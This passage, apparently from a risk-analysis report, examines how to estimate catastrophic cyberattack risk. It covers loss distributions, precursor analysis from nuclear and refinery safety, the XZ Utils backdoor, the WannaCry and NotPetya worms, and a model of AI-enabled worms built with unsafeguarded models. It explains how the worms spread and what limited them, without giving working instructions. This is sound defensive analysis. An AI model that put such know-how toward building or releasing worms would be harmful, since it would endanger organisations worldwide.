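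The annex lists 6,949 losses in 13 countries, but the model uses only each country's largest loss in each year, so the preferred version is fitted to just 46 data points. Its shape parameter of 1.32 corresponds to an exponent of b ≈ 0.76. Across the economists' six versions, the exponent ranged from about 0.5 to 1.1, so even whether the mean is finite depends on the version.

The rise since 2017 is weaker evidence than the exponent. According to the annex, the one-in-ten estimate fluctuates substantially from year to year, so comparing two particular years can exaggerate or hide a trend. The model also uses the same shape parameter for every year, so the increase must come from changes in the countries' characteristics, in operating incomes or in the weight each country receives, and can't show that the tail became heavier. The estimated level is still plausible, given the $1.5 billion Bybit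 theft.

These are direct losses, which include fines, ransoms and income lost during a stoppage. Share prices suggest higher costs. Barbosa and colleagues found that in about 90% of cases, a company's market value fell after an incident by more than the direct loss it reported.

### One firm's loss and one event's damage

Even a complete account of a firm's own losses leaves out most of the harm in a catastrophe. A company can't lose much more than it owns, but its failure can do far greater harm to others. If an electricity supplier is shut down for a week, it loses a week's revenue and has to pay for repairs, while its customers lose production and food, and some may die. One event can also hit many firms through shared software. Few companies are worth $100 billion, but 10,000 companies that lose $10 million each would together lose that much. An exponent for single firms' losses therefore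 can't give the probability that an event causes at least $100 billion in losses.

In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) instead studied events with at least two victims. They used a Google language model to read insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and group those with a common cause. This produced more than 150 events from over 5,000 claims. They checked 600 classified claims by hand and found four errors.

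The claims didn't measure the full economic loss, because insurance policies have deductibles and limits, so Henderson and colleagues ranked events by the number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims available each year. An existing catalogue of catastrophes lists four events from the period, each with losses of around $1 billion or more, and all four were among the ten largest in this ranking. The largest was the mass theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit. The estimated exponent was 0.74, close to the result for data breaches.

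| What is measured | Tail exponent | How much rarer is an event ten times larger? |
|---|---|---|
| Records lost in one breach | 0.7 | 5 times |
| Money lost by one company | typically below 0.5 | about 3 times or less |
| Money lost by one French complainant | 1.24 (about 1.0 by other methods) | 17 times (about 10 times) |
| Largest company loss in a country in one year | 0.76 | 6 times |
| Victims of one event | 0.74 | 5.5 times |

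An exponent for the number of victims or records also applies to financial losses only if the cost per victim or record is constant. Henderson and colleagues cite research that the cost per record falls as breaches grow. If total cost rose as the 0.7th power of the number of records, an exponent of 0.7 for records would become an exponent of 1 for financial losses. The faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 caused the largest economic loss of the four catastrophes, about $1.7 billion, but ranked third by number of victims.

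Henderson and colleagues also extended the power law to events that nobody has seen. They expect an event the size of MOVEit about every 4 years, one ten times larger every 28 years, and one a hundred times larger every 206 years. They put the losses from MOVEit at $2 billion, a generous figure, so an event a hundred times larger would cost $200 billion. To gauge the uncertainty, they repeated the fit on 10,000 random resamplings of their data. The standard deviation of the 206-year estimate was 621 years.

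Averaging waiting times this way makes the danger look smaller than averaging probabilities would. Suppose two fits are equally plausible, one implying an event every 20 years and the other every 392 years. The average wait is 206 years, but the average annual rate is 2.6%, or one event every 38 years.

The historical record raises a further doubt. If MOVEit is valued at $1 billion, its figure in the catalogue, then nine events since 1998 have been at least ten times its size. At a rate of one every 28 years, we would expect one. Henderson and colleagues reply that only three of the nine happened after 2004, and that victim counts translate imperfectly into money. Both points are fair, but they imply that five years of insurance claims may not describe another period well.

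### Power laws, lognormals and ceilings

*Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) fitted the sizes of data breaches with a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed but not a power law. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, a pattern that arises when many independent factors multiply together. The distribution can produce enormous events, but each further tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by a larger factor than the last, and the mean is always finite.

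Henderson and colleagues tested this alternative on their multi-victim events, along with a power law with a cut-off, which follows the ordinary power law at first and then falls away much faster. Both fitted slightly better than the pure power law, but the difference was not statistically significant. They kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst-case estimate. That makes sense for an insurer testing its reserves, but it means they did not choose the curve behind the 206-year figure for its fit to the data.

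A wide lognormal is hard to tell apart from a power law because the two curves closely resemble each other over the range that contains nearly all the data. In the invented example below, 200 incidents each cost more than $1 million. One column follows a power law with b = 0.7, and the other follows the upper part of a lognormal with a median of $10,000, where one standard deviation is a factor of about 32.

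| Loss greater than | Expected number, power law | Expected number, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 40 | 50 |
| $100 million | 8 | 8 |
| $1 billion | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| $10 billion | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| $100 billion | 0.06 | 0.003 |

Chance could easily explain a difference between 40 and 50, or between one billion-dollar loss and two, so 200 incidents would rarely be enough to tell which curve is right. Yet a $100 billion event is about 19 times as likely under the power law as under the lognormal. A larger sample of ordinary incidents would help separate the two curves within the observed range, but it couldn't show that the better curve still holds for losses a hundred times as large as any in the sample, which may involve different attackers and different kinds of damage.

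The tail of any real loss distribution has an upper limit. For stolen records, that limit is fairly close, since a breach a hundred times the size of TJX's would involve 9 billion records, more than one for every person alive. The limit on financial losses is much further off. Annual world output is roughly a thousand times $100 billion, so the limit on total wealth does little to rule out a loss of that size.

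Human responses could make the curve drop below a power law much sooner. Henderson and colleagues note that during NotPetya, companies that had not yet been infected began switching off their computers as they heard about the attack. Such reactions would make a pure power law too pessimistic. How much they would help depends on the attack, because switching off computers can stop software that is still spreading but can't undo damage that has already happened everywhere at once.

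## Can routine incident counts reveal a change in catastrophic risk?

Suppose AI has raised the annual chance of a $100 billion cyberattack from 1% to 4%, as in the invented comparison of Year A with Year B. To detect the change before such an attack happens, an analyst can look at how long the world has gone without one, the sizes of ordinary losses, or attacks that came close to catastrophe. Years without such an attack are very weak evidence of whether the risk has changed. Ordinary losses help only if they share causes with catastrophic ones. Near misses are more promising, but data on them is hard to collect.

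### Quiet years

If a catastrophe has the same chance p every year, independently of other years, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore 90% likely when p is 1% and 66% likely when p is 4%. An analyst who initially considered both values equally likely would, after those ten years, give 1% a probability of only 58%, and would need about 96 such years in total to reach 95%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, because it is four times as likely in any year at 4% as at 1%, enough to cancel out about 45 years without one.

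Surgeons have the same problem when a new operation has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder written for them, recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the 95% confidence interval for its probability runs from zero to about 3/n (*Rule of three and the Chebyshev inequality*, 2023). For 20 years without a catastrophe, the upper limit is 3/20, or 15% a year, so that record can't rule out a risk that would produce a catastrophe about every seven years.

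The 15% is an upper limit, so using it as a best estimate would probably overstate the risk. For a $100 billion event, it would imply expected annual harm of $15 billion, which could draw money away from better-established dangers. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that limits meant to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. They recommend starting from an informative prior, an explicit initial estimate that uses everything already known about the risk. With no events to count, the choice of prior strongly affects the result. After 20 years without an event, two standard priors meant to assume very little, the uniform and the Jeffreys, give average estimates of the annual risk of 4.5% and 2.4%.

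These calculations also assume that the risk has stayed constant. If a new AI model changed it a year ago, only one year of data reflects the new risk. After one year without a catastrophic attack, the exact 95% upper limit on the annual chance of one is 95%. After three such years, it is 63%. An analyst who also counts the years before the model assumes that it didn't change the risk, which is what the analysis is meant to test.

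### The sizes of ordinary losses

Ordinary incidents are common enough to measure, but a typical loss barely changes when the tail becomes heavier. Suppose that 1,000 incidents a year cost more than $1 million each, that their sizes follow a power law, and that the tail exponent b falls from 1.2 to 1.0. The median loss, $1 million × 2^(1/b), rises only from about $1.8 million to $2 million.

| | b = 1.2 | b = 1.0 |
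|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $1.78 million | $2 million |
| Losses above $100 million per year | 4 | 10 |
| Losses above $1 billion per year | 0.25 | 1 |
| Losses above $10 billion per year | 0.016 | 0.1 |

The median loss rises by 12%, while losses above $10 billion (10,000 times the minimum) become about six times as frequent. Few analysts would consider the change in the median significant, because the median ransom demand in the Sophos survey of French victims changed by 22% in a single year.

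An analyst would do better to estimate the exponent, because every loss above the minimum contributes to the estimate. For n losses, the standard error of the usual estimate is about b/√n. With 100 losses from each period, the drop of 0.2 would be only 1.3 times its standard error, and chance could easily produce a drop that large. An 80% chance of detecting the drop would require roughly 480 losses from each period. The database that Malavasi and colleagues used held 719 malicious data breaches with known losses over 13 years, or about 55 a year. At that rate, collecting 480 losses would take almost nine years.

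Methods that search for such changes can also find ones that never happened. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) tested several methods on 1,000 artificial series of 600 events. Halfway through each series, the tail exponent rose from 1.05 to 1.55, which made an event 10,000 times the minimum size 100 times rarer. Most of the methods failed to identify that there was exactly one change, let alone locate it, and finding too many changes was a common error. One method performed comparatively well, so detecting a change isn't hopeless, but each series had 300 events on each side of the change.

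All this assumes that the whole distribution of losses shifts together. If AI affects only the largest attacks, even data on a million ordinary losses won't reveal the change.

### Extrapolating from a mixture of crime and sabotage

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with events larger than most or all of those in the data. The IMF's model of the worst loss in each country and year was one application. Another uses the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. Under this theorem, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution more and more closely as the threshold rises. An analyst can therefore fit a generalized Pareto curve to the losses above a high threshold, without modeling those below it, and estimate the chance of a loss ten or a hundred times larger.

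Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied the theory to 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties. The tail appeared heavy enough for an infinite mean, but casualties cannot exceed the world's population. To account for this limit, they rescaled the data so that the limit became infinity, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. The estimated mean was at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded conflicts, since samples from heavy-tailed distributions usually contain too few of the rare, very large events.

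The extrapolation works only if the same stable process produces both the losses above the threshold and the far larger ones, which is doubtful for cyber incidents. In the invented example below, ordinary crime causes 1,000 losses a year above $1 million, with b = 1.5. Separately, a saboteur succeeds about once every 50 years. Each act of sabotage causes a loss of more than $10 billion, and half cause losses of more than $100 billion.

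| Loss greater than | From crime, per year | From sabotage, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 32 | 0.02 |
| $100 million | 1 | 0.02 |
| $1 billion | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| $10 billion | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| $100 billion | 0.00003 | 0.01 |

Ten years of records would contain about 10,000 crimes, and there is an 82% chance that they would contain no sabotage. An analyst who fitted a curve to records without sabotage would describe crime correctly but conclude that a $100 billion loss happens about once in 32,000 years, when the true figure is once in 100 years. If sabotage then became twice as common, the average number of incidents per year would rise from 1,000.02 to 1,000.04.

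The theorem still applies to this mixture. A curve fitted to losses above $10 billion would describe the right events, because nearly all losses that large come from sabotage, but collecting even ten of them would take about 500 years. A usable threshold has to be low enough to leave some data and high enough to exclude ordinary crime, and cyber incidents may have no such threshold.

Deadly violence is an example of small and large events following different curves. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson studied violence ranging from murders to world wars in the mid-20th century. Fagan and colleagues recount that he found a slope of about 2.4 for events with up to 1,000 dead and 1.5 for larger ones, which correspond to tail exponents of 1.4 and 0.5. If the curve for smaller events also held for larger ones, a conflict with a million dead would be about 16,000 times rarer than one with a thousand.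 On the curve for larger events, it is only about 32 times rarer.

Extrapolating from routine incidents to catastrophic ones would be easier to defend if one curve fitted the whole range. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* argues that common small wars and rare catastrophic ones do not differ fundamentally in their statistics, because a single power law describes both. There is no comparable evidence for cyberattacks, because too few very destructive ones have happened to compare their curve with that of ordinary cybercrime.

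### Injury rates at BP's refineries

Managers in heavy industry have also used common accidents to judge the risk of disasters. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. People usually draw these figures as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. The triangle suggests that a company can prevent deaths by preventing small accidents, which is reasonable when the same hazard causes both. A worker who slips on an oily floor, for example, may get a bruise or a fractured skull. But the figures don't help predict explosions if slips and explosions have different causes. *Zero as a Semiotic*, a blog post, criticizes the diagram for making causes look hierarchical and governed by ratios.

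On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker. The panel's report (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety covers leaks, corrosion, excessive pressure and other failures that can release dangerous materials or cause an explosion.

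BP mistook its greatly improved injury rates for a sign that it was managing process hazards acceptably, which the panel concluded had created "a false sense of confidence". At all five of BP's US refineries, the panel found instances of staff tolerating serious departures from safe practice. The company's systems also did not ensure that equipment inspections, tests of critical alarms or investigations of near misses happened on time. These findings show that one set of figures can improve while serious weaknesses remain in another part of the same business. They don't prove that attention to injury rates led to the Texas City explosion, because the panel was not asked to establish its cause.

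BP had some warning, because two other fatal incidents had occurred at the refinery in 2004, according to the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. In its own report on the explosion, the CSB called for better incident reporting and new indicators of safety performance. An electricity supplier could make BP's mistake by tracking how many employees click on forged emails. A lower number is a good sign for the supplier's office computers, but it may have little bearing on whether an intruder could take over its operational technology, the computers and controllers that run its physical equipment.

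### The dispute over whether war has declined

Few very large wars have begun since 1945, and researchers disagree about whether the risk has fallen or the world has been lucky. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates a 2018 analysis of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Large wars, defined as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940.

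To test whether this could be luck, Clauset simulated histories in which the chance of a war being large never changed. Each kept the real starting dates but gave every war a size drawn at random from the sizes of all 95. In 62% of the simulated histories, at least one stretch of 64 years or more had no more than five large wars, as the real period from 1940 to 2003 did. The present pattern would have to last about another 100 years to become statistically significant. Even if no large war had happened after 2003, it would reach significance only a few decades sooner.

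Cirillo and Taleb likewise found no trend in the number of large conflicts over the last 500 years. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) adds that analysts who rely on year-on-year changes in the average underestimate the risk of violent conflict.

Failing to detect a decline does not show that none occurred. Clauset acknowledges that 95 wars give any test little statistical power, and that the data rule out a dramatic shift but not a smaller one. However, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, model wars of every size instead of only the largest, and identify 1950 as the most likely date of a change for the better. Fagan and colleagues also found changes around 1910 and 1950, whether they used absolute deaths or deaths relative to world population.

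In some of the other studies, the result depends on the measure. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no noticeable decline in severity in the absolute numbers of battle deaths. According to the *Hemoclysm Working Paper*, Spagat and van Weezel found a downward shift from 1950 only in deaths per 100,000 people. That rate is suited to estimating an average person's risk of dying in battle, but estimating the chance of another world war requires the absolute size of wars.

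Studying wars of every size gives researchers more data, but it can reveal a change in the risk of world wars only if small and large wars change together. Clauset's results give some reason to doubt that they do, because the power law fits only wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Smaller wars deviate slightly from it, and Clauset thinks this may reflect a different process.

Analysts of cyber catastrophes have less data than either side in this dispute. The war data contain 24 large wars in 181 years, and even a halving of their frequency didn't settle it. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset says a model might detect a change sooner if it included where wars were fought, who fought them and why. Cyber analysts could similarly study how attacks unfold as well as count them.

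### When catastrophes share steps with ordinary attacks

Routine data are much more useful if a catastrophic attack has to follow the same steps as an ordinary one. Suppose a saboteur has a 10% chance of breaking into an electricity supplier, a 5% chance of then reaching the controllers, and a 2% chance of then cutting off power on a large scale. The chance of completing all three steps is 10% × 5% × 2%, or one in 10,000. If better passwords and faster patching reduce the first figure to 5%, the overall chance halves.

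Ransomware gangs often break in the same way that attackers attempting a catastrophe would, so their success rate is evidence about the first step of a catastrophic attack. If attackers got better at breaking in, the change could become visible quickly because there are thousands of ransomware attempts a year. An analyst who knew only that catastrophes are rare would miss it.

There is less evidence about the later steps, and ransomware figures don't measure how many people are attempting sabotage. If the number of attempts quadrupled while the chance of breaking in halved, the risk of catastrophe would double even though breaking in had become harder. Whether capable attackers will try depends on their motives and restraint, which have to be assessed separately.

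### Precursor analysis in nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators have a formal method for learning from near misses. In 1978, a review committee recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) make more use of operating experience. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island (National Academy of Engineering, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, 2004). A precursor is an event that would have damaged the reactor core if certain other things had also gone wrong.

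The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. Plant operators have to report certain failures, and reviewers screen out about 85% of the 100 to 200 reports each year. Analysts study the rest more closely, often with a risk model of the plant. They enter the failures that happened in the model and give all other equipment its usual chance of failing. The model then calculates the probability that the event would have led to core damage.

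For example, suppose a plant loses its outside power supply while one of its two backup generators is under repair. If the other generator has a one in 100 chance of failing, and the remaining emergency cooling a one in 50 chance, the probability of core damage is one in 5,000. When equipment breaks but no emergency occurs, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result of either calculation is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

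Counting precursors produces many more observations than counting meltdowns would. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Of these, 262 were precursors. The estimated probability of core damage exceeded one in 1,000 for 26 of them and one in ten for three.

A count of precursors can still mislead. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors for 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. But two of them account for about 65% of the total risk, which shows no statistically significant trend over the decade. The overall count can also hide a specific weakness. Emergency diesel generators were involved in 16 precursors in the last three years of the period, equalling the programme's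 record.

The method depends on failure rates that stay fairly stable and on models that include the main ways a plant can fail. Attackers are harder to model because they adapt. An attacker may wait to cut the power until a backup generator is under repair, while the timing of a storm doesn't depend on the repair. The NRC programme avoids the problem by leaving out security-related reports.

### XZ Utils and other cyber near misses

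XZ Utils is a free program for compressing data, and nearly 30,000 software packages in the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). From October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan worked to gain trust within the project (*Closing the Chain*, 2025). Other online accounts questioned whether the original maintainer could cope, until Jia Tan became a maintainer too (DFRLab, *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor*, 2024). In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor, hidden code that could give an attacker control of affected computers.

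The engineer Andres Freund found the xz backdoor after noticing that logging in to a test computer used an unusual amount of processing power. With the backdoor installed, an attempted login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund (2024) announced the discovery on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Few Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions by then, and those that had used them mostly in pre-release software. The Wilson Center's *How to Secure Open Source Software* suggests that, if undetected, the backdoor might have led to a wave of ransomware or given a state hidden access to a great many systems.

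A database of losses would probably omit the case, because it has no known victim, ransom or stolen data. But it is very informative as a precursor. The project's vetting of maintainers and its review of the code before release both failed. Stable Linux versions adopt new software only after a delay, which gave one person time to notice something odd. An analyst in the nuclear tradition would ask how likely the backdoor was to reach millions of computers before anyone noticed. No tested model can estimate that probability, so experts would have to judge it.

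They would also have to judge what the attacker wanted. *Closing the Chain* divides the XZ Utils operation into standard attack techniques and finds none for collecting data, stealing it or causing damage, because the operation never got that far. The case is good evidence that one attacker can come close to compromising a large share of the world's servers at once, but much weaker evidence about the chance that someone would use such access for destruction. The Volt Typhoon intrusions into US infrastructure could serve as precursors too. The intruders got past the first step at real operators, and an investigator could ask how many barriers remained between them and the equipment.

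Analysts would need to collect near misses systematically to follow changes over time. *That Was Close!* (Bair, Bellovin and colleagues, 2018) proposed a Cyber Safety Reporting System based on how aviation learns from near misses. The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* notes that companies keep incidents secret for fear of liability, and that the missing share is hard to measure because companies decide for themselves what to report. Nuclear operators have much less discretion over what to report, which is one reason a trend in nuclear precursors is easier to trust.

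Attackers also hide their failures. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in Lawfare that the XZ Utils backdoor was almost certainly not the only operation of its kind, and that nobody knows whether a dozen or a hundred others are under way. If defenders use AI models to search old code and find three more such backdoors next year, analysts will need to know how much code the defenders searched before concluding that attackers have become more active.

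## How can one software flaw harm thousands of organisations at once?

The XZ Utils backdoor was dangerous because so many servers would have run the same altered code. A *common-mode failure* happens when many systems fail at once because they share a component or a flaw. It is the most direct way for one attack to cause thousands of losses, and we can learn very little about it from the incident rate.

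Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious break-in every year, so that an average of ten firms suffer one annually. If the risks are independent, the number falls between 4 and 16 in about 96% of years, and the chance that all 1,000 firms suffer a break-in in the same year is effectively zero. Now suppose that all the firms run the same program, and that 1% is the yearly chance of an attacker exploiting a flaw in it everywhere at once. The average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 firms suffer a break-in together in 1% of years and none does in the rest. Ten years of records would have a 90% chance of containing no break-ins, so these firms would probably look safer than the independent ones.

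Real firms have both kinds of risk. Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 0.9% chance per year of a break-in caused by its own mistakes and a 0.1% chance of one caused by a flaw they all share. If the first figure falls to 0.7% and the second rises to 0.2%, there will be about seven break-ins in an ordinary year instead of nine, but the chance of all 1,000 firms being broken into at once will double.

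A thousand organisations hit at the same time can also lose more in total than if they were hit separately, because they compete for the same repair specialists and their customers can't switch to rivals that are also down. One flaw can cause this kind of simultaneous failure without an attacker, as the faulty CrowdStrike update showed.

### The dispute over software monoculture

In 2003 Dan Geer and six other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, which argued that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk. Most of the world's computers ran Windows, so most were vulnerable at the same time to the same worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Geer and his co-authors compared this to monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a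 critical industry or a government.

Critics pointed out that the publisher was a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors. A more serious objection is that diversity makes a total failure less likely but a partial failure more likely. Suppose a company switches from one operating system to three, divided equally among its computers, and each system has an independent 1% chance per year of a disastrous flaw. The chance of losing every computer falls from 1% to one in a million, but the chance of losing at least a third of them rises from 1% to about 3%. If an intruder can get from any third of the network to the rest, the company is worse off than it was with one system.

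In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Fred Schneider and Ken Birman defend uniform software, arguing that administrators can configure it more reliably. They recommend combining it with automated diversity, which makes each copy of a program slightly different internally. Uniformity also lets one supplier protect everyone. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI study by Halstead and Righetti (2026), reports that the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90% when Microsoft changed the default patching settings in Windows XP in 2004.

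Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson estimated in *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004) that a worm that attacked a widely used Windows service and destroyed data could cause $50 billion or more in direct damage. They multiplied the number of infected computers by the cost per computer of repairs, lost data and lost working time. They described their estimates as approximations at best.

That figure is a worst case with no probability attached, so it can't show how much prevention is worth. It also depends on damage rising in proportion to the number of infections, which may not hold once a company has stopped work. Individual hackers had regularly released worms that infected thousands or millions of computers, but Halstead and Righetti find that such attacks became rare after 2005 as email filters and patching improved. This seemed to support the sceptics, but in 2017 two worms spread through Windows file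 sharing, the service Weaver and Paxson had singled out as a target.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Both worms relied on exploits developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency had used one of them, EternalBlue, for at least five years before a group called the Shadow Brokers stole it. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. Before the patch, about 400 million computers had the flaw that EternalBlue exploits.

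WannaCry began to spread on 12 May, without needing any mistake by the user. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected some 230,000 computers in about seven hours. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) puts the total at more than 300,000, in 150 countries. A security researcher then registered a web address that the worm tried to contact, and learned only afterwards that the worm stopped encrypting files if that address was live. The security firm Kryptos Logic claims that this kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections.

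North Korea apparently released WannaCry to raise money, but the malware's payment addresses received only about $250,000. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at $1 billion to $4 billion, or at least $4,000 for every dollar of ransom. They are less confident in this range than in their NotPetya figure because they estimated part of it by scaling up the costs to English hospitals.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian state hackers had compromised the maker of an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. From there the worm spread through company networks using the leaked exploits. It also used passwords it found on infected computers, so even patched computers were vulnerable. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their files. The attackers had designed it to spread within networks and not between them, which largely confined it to organisations with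 the Ukrainian program, but some of those were multinationals. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data, and recovered partly because a power cut in Ghana had taken one backup server offline before the worm reached it.

NotPetya infected perhaps 670,000 computers, about three quarters of them in Ukraine. The best study of its cost, by Crosignani and colleagues (2023), found that eight large firms outside Ukraine lost $1.8 billion and their customers lost another $7.3 billion. Four fifths of the measured damage therefore fell on companies that were harmed because they depended on a victim. The $9.1 billion total may be too high, because competitors probably gained some of the lost business, or too low, because it leaves out governments and Ukrainian companies. A cruder calculation based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about national losses gives $2.6 billion.

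### How much worse the worms could have been

Both attacks exploited a flaw that already had a patch, and both had limits built into their code. Halstead and Righetti made three rough estimates of the damage the attacks would have done without those limits and compared them with scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's.

| Assumption | Damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for 2 to 13 more hours, with no patch available | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Growth never slows |
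| NotPetya costs the whole world 0.5% of GDP, as claimed for Ukraine | $408 billion | Relies on one minister's claim |
| NotPetya destroys 5% of the world's computers | $25 billion | Counts only replacement costs |
| A worm spreads by email to 250,000 to 613,000 companies (Lloyd's) | $85 billion to $193 billion | Parts of the method are unexplained |

The $25 billion figure appears to be an arithmetic error. With the stated inputs, replacing 100 million destroyed computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion.

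The trillion-dollar result assumes that infections keep doubling every 1.2 hours until the worm runs out of vulnerable computers. But defenders would disconnect machines, and the worm would find fewer new targets as it spread. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest would add less damage. Halstead and Righetti conclude that a worst-case version of the worm could plausibly have cost around $100 billion in 2017. They doubt a similar worm would be as effective today. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and newer security software can detect suspicious behaviour even when the exploit is unknown. Halstead and Righetti use $150 billion as a rough upper limit for the cost of an attack now.

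### A risk model for AI-enabled worms

Halstead and Righetti's main aim is to estimate how much AI could add to the risk of worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. They calculate the risk as follows:

1. Divide attackers into five classes, from about a million hobbyists to about five leading states.
2. For each class, estimate *capability*, the chance that its members could build such a worm within a year.
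3. Estimate *willingness*, the chance that at least one member would release the worm if able to.
4. Multiply the two to get p, the chance of an attack from that class, and combine the classes: P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅).
5. Multiply the result by the damage, set at $1 billion to $150 billion.
6. Repeat the calculation with more capable AI, and subtract the original result.

The calculation covers only the first major worm in a year, because that attack might prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

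The main bottleneck they find is what they call an elite exploit, which needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely, gives administrator-level control or higher, and works on more than 10 million systems. NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year on EternalBlue. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an exploit of this kind, whereas the part of a worm that encrypts or wipes files costs about $1,000. The only two major worms since 2009 appeared within about ten weeks of the Shadow Brokers' leak, which also suggests that a lack of exploits had been limiting such worms.

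The other steps still require skill. Anyone could download the leaked exploits, yet no criminal or lone hacker used them to cause comparable damage before most computers had the patch. Even the North Korean team made many errors. The table gives Halstead and Righetti's median estimates, assuming no further AI progress, and the willingness estimates from their survey of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments).

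| Attacker | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest | Someone is willing | Willing, experts | Willing, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of ten | 6% | 33% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Team of 100, state-level | 33% | 100% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Team of 1,000, state-level | 95% | 100% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

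The people most likely to be willing to release a major worm are therefore the least able to do it. The study's median estimates imply about a 4% chance of a major worm each year, nearly all of it from states.

In the AI scenario, a quarter of individual professional hackers can write elite exploits after three months of full-time work with a freely downloadable model that has no safeguards. Changing only this figure in the table, from 0.1% to 25%, raises the yearly chance from about 4% to 6%. If the same AI also raised those hackers' chance of completing the remaining steps, the second bottleneck, from 8% to 50%, the yearly chance would reach about 14%. Halstead and Righetti think an AI model able to write elite exploits would probably help with the other steps too, since both depend on general coding ability.

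Their full simulations, which draw each input from a range, estimate the added damage from the first worm at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They also asked the survey respondents directly about the overall risk. In the AI scenario, the median expert estimated a 41% chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, 3.5 times the figure without it. The median superforecaster estimated 15%, a threefold increase. Expected annual harm from all such worms rose from $15 billion to $67 billion among experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion among superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti consider the starting figures implausibly high, because the record since 2009 suggests about $1 billion a year.

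The evidence behind these numbers is thin. Only four experts and 13 superforecasters supplied the final estimates of capability and willingness, and they disagreed with the study's own estimate of whether criminal or terrorist teams would release a worm. That estimate, 4%, reflects such groups' avoidance of mass destruction so far. If the superforecasters' 90% is closer to the truth, a modest improvement in those teams' skills would matter much more.

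The model's structure probably also makes it understate the risk in two ways. First, it assumes that everyone in a class has the same ability, so "a quarter of these hackers can do it" becomes a one in four chance that all of them can. But a quarter of at least 10,000 hackers is at least 2,500 people, and the chance that at least one of them is willing is more than a quarter of the chance that anyone in the whole class is. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that they should perhaps have included the number of attackers separately. Second, the model covers only attackers who develop their own exploits, whereas WannaCry and NotPetya both used stolen ones.

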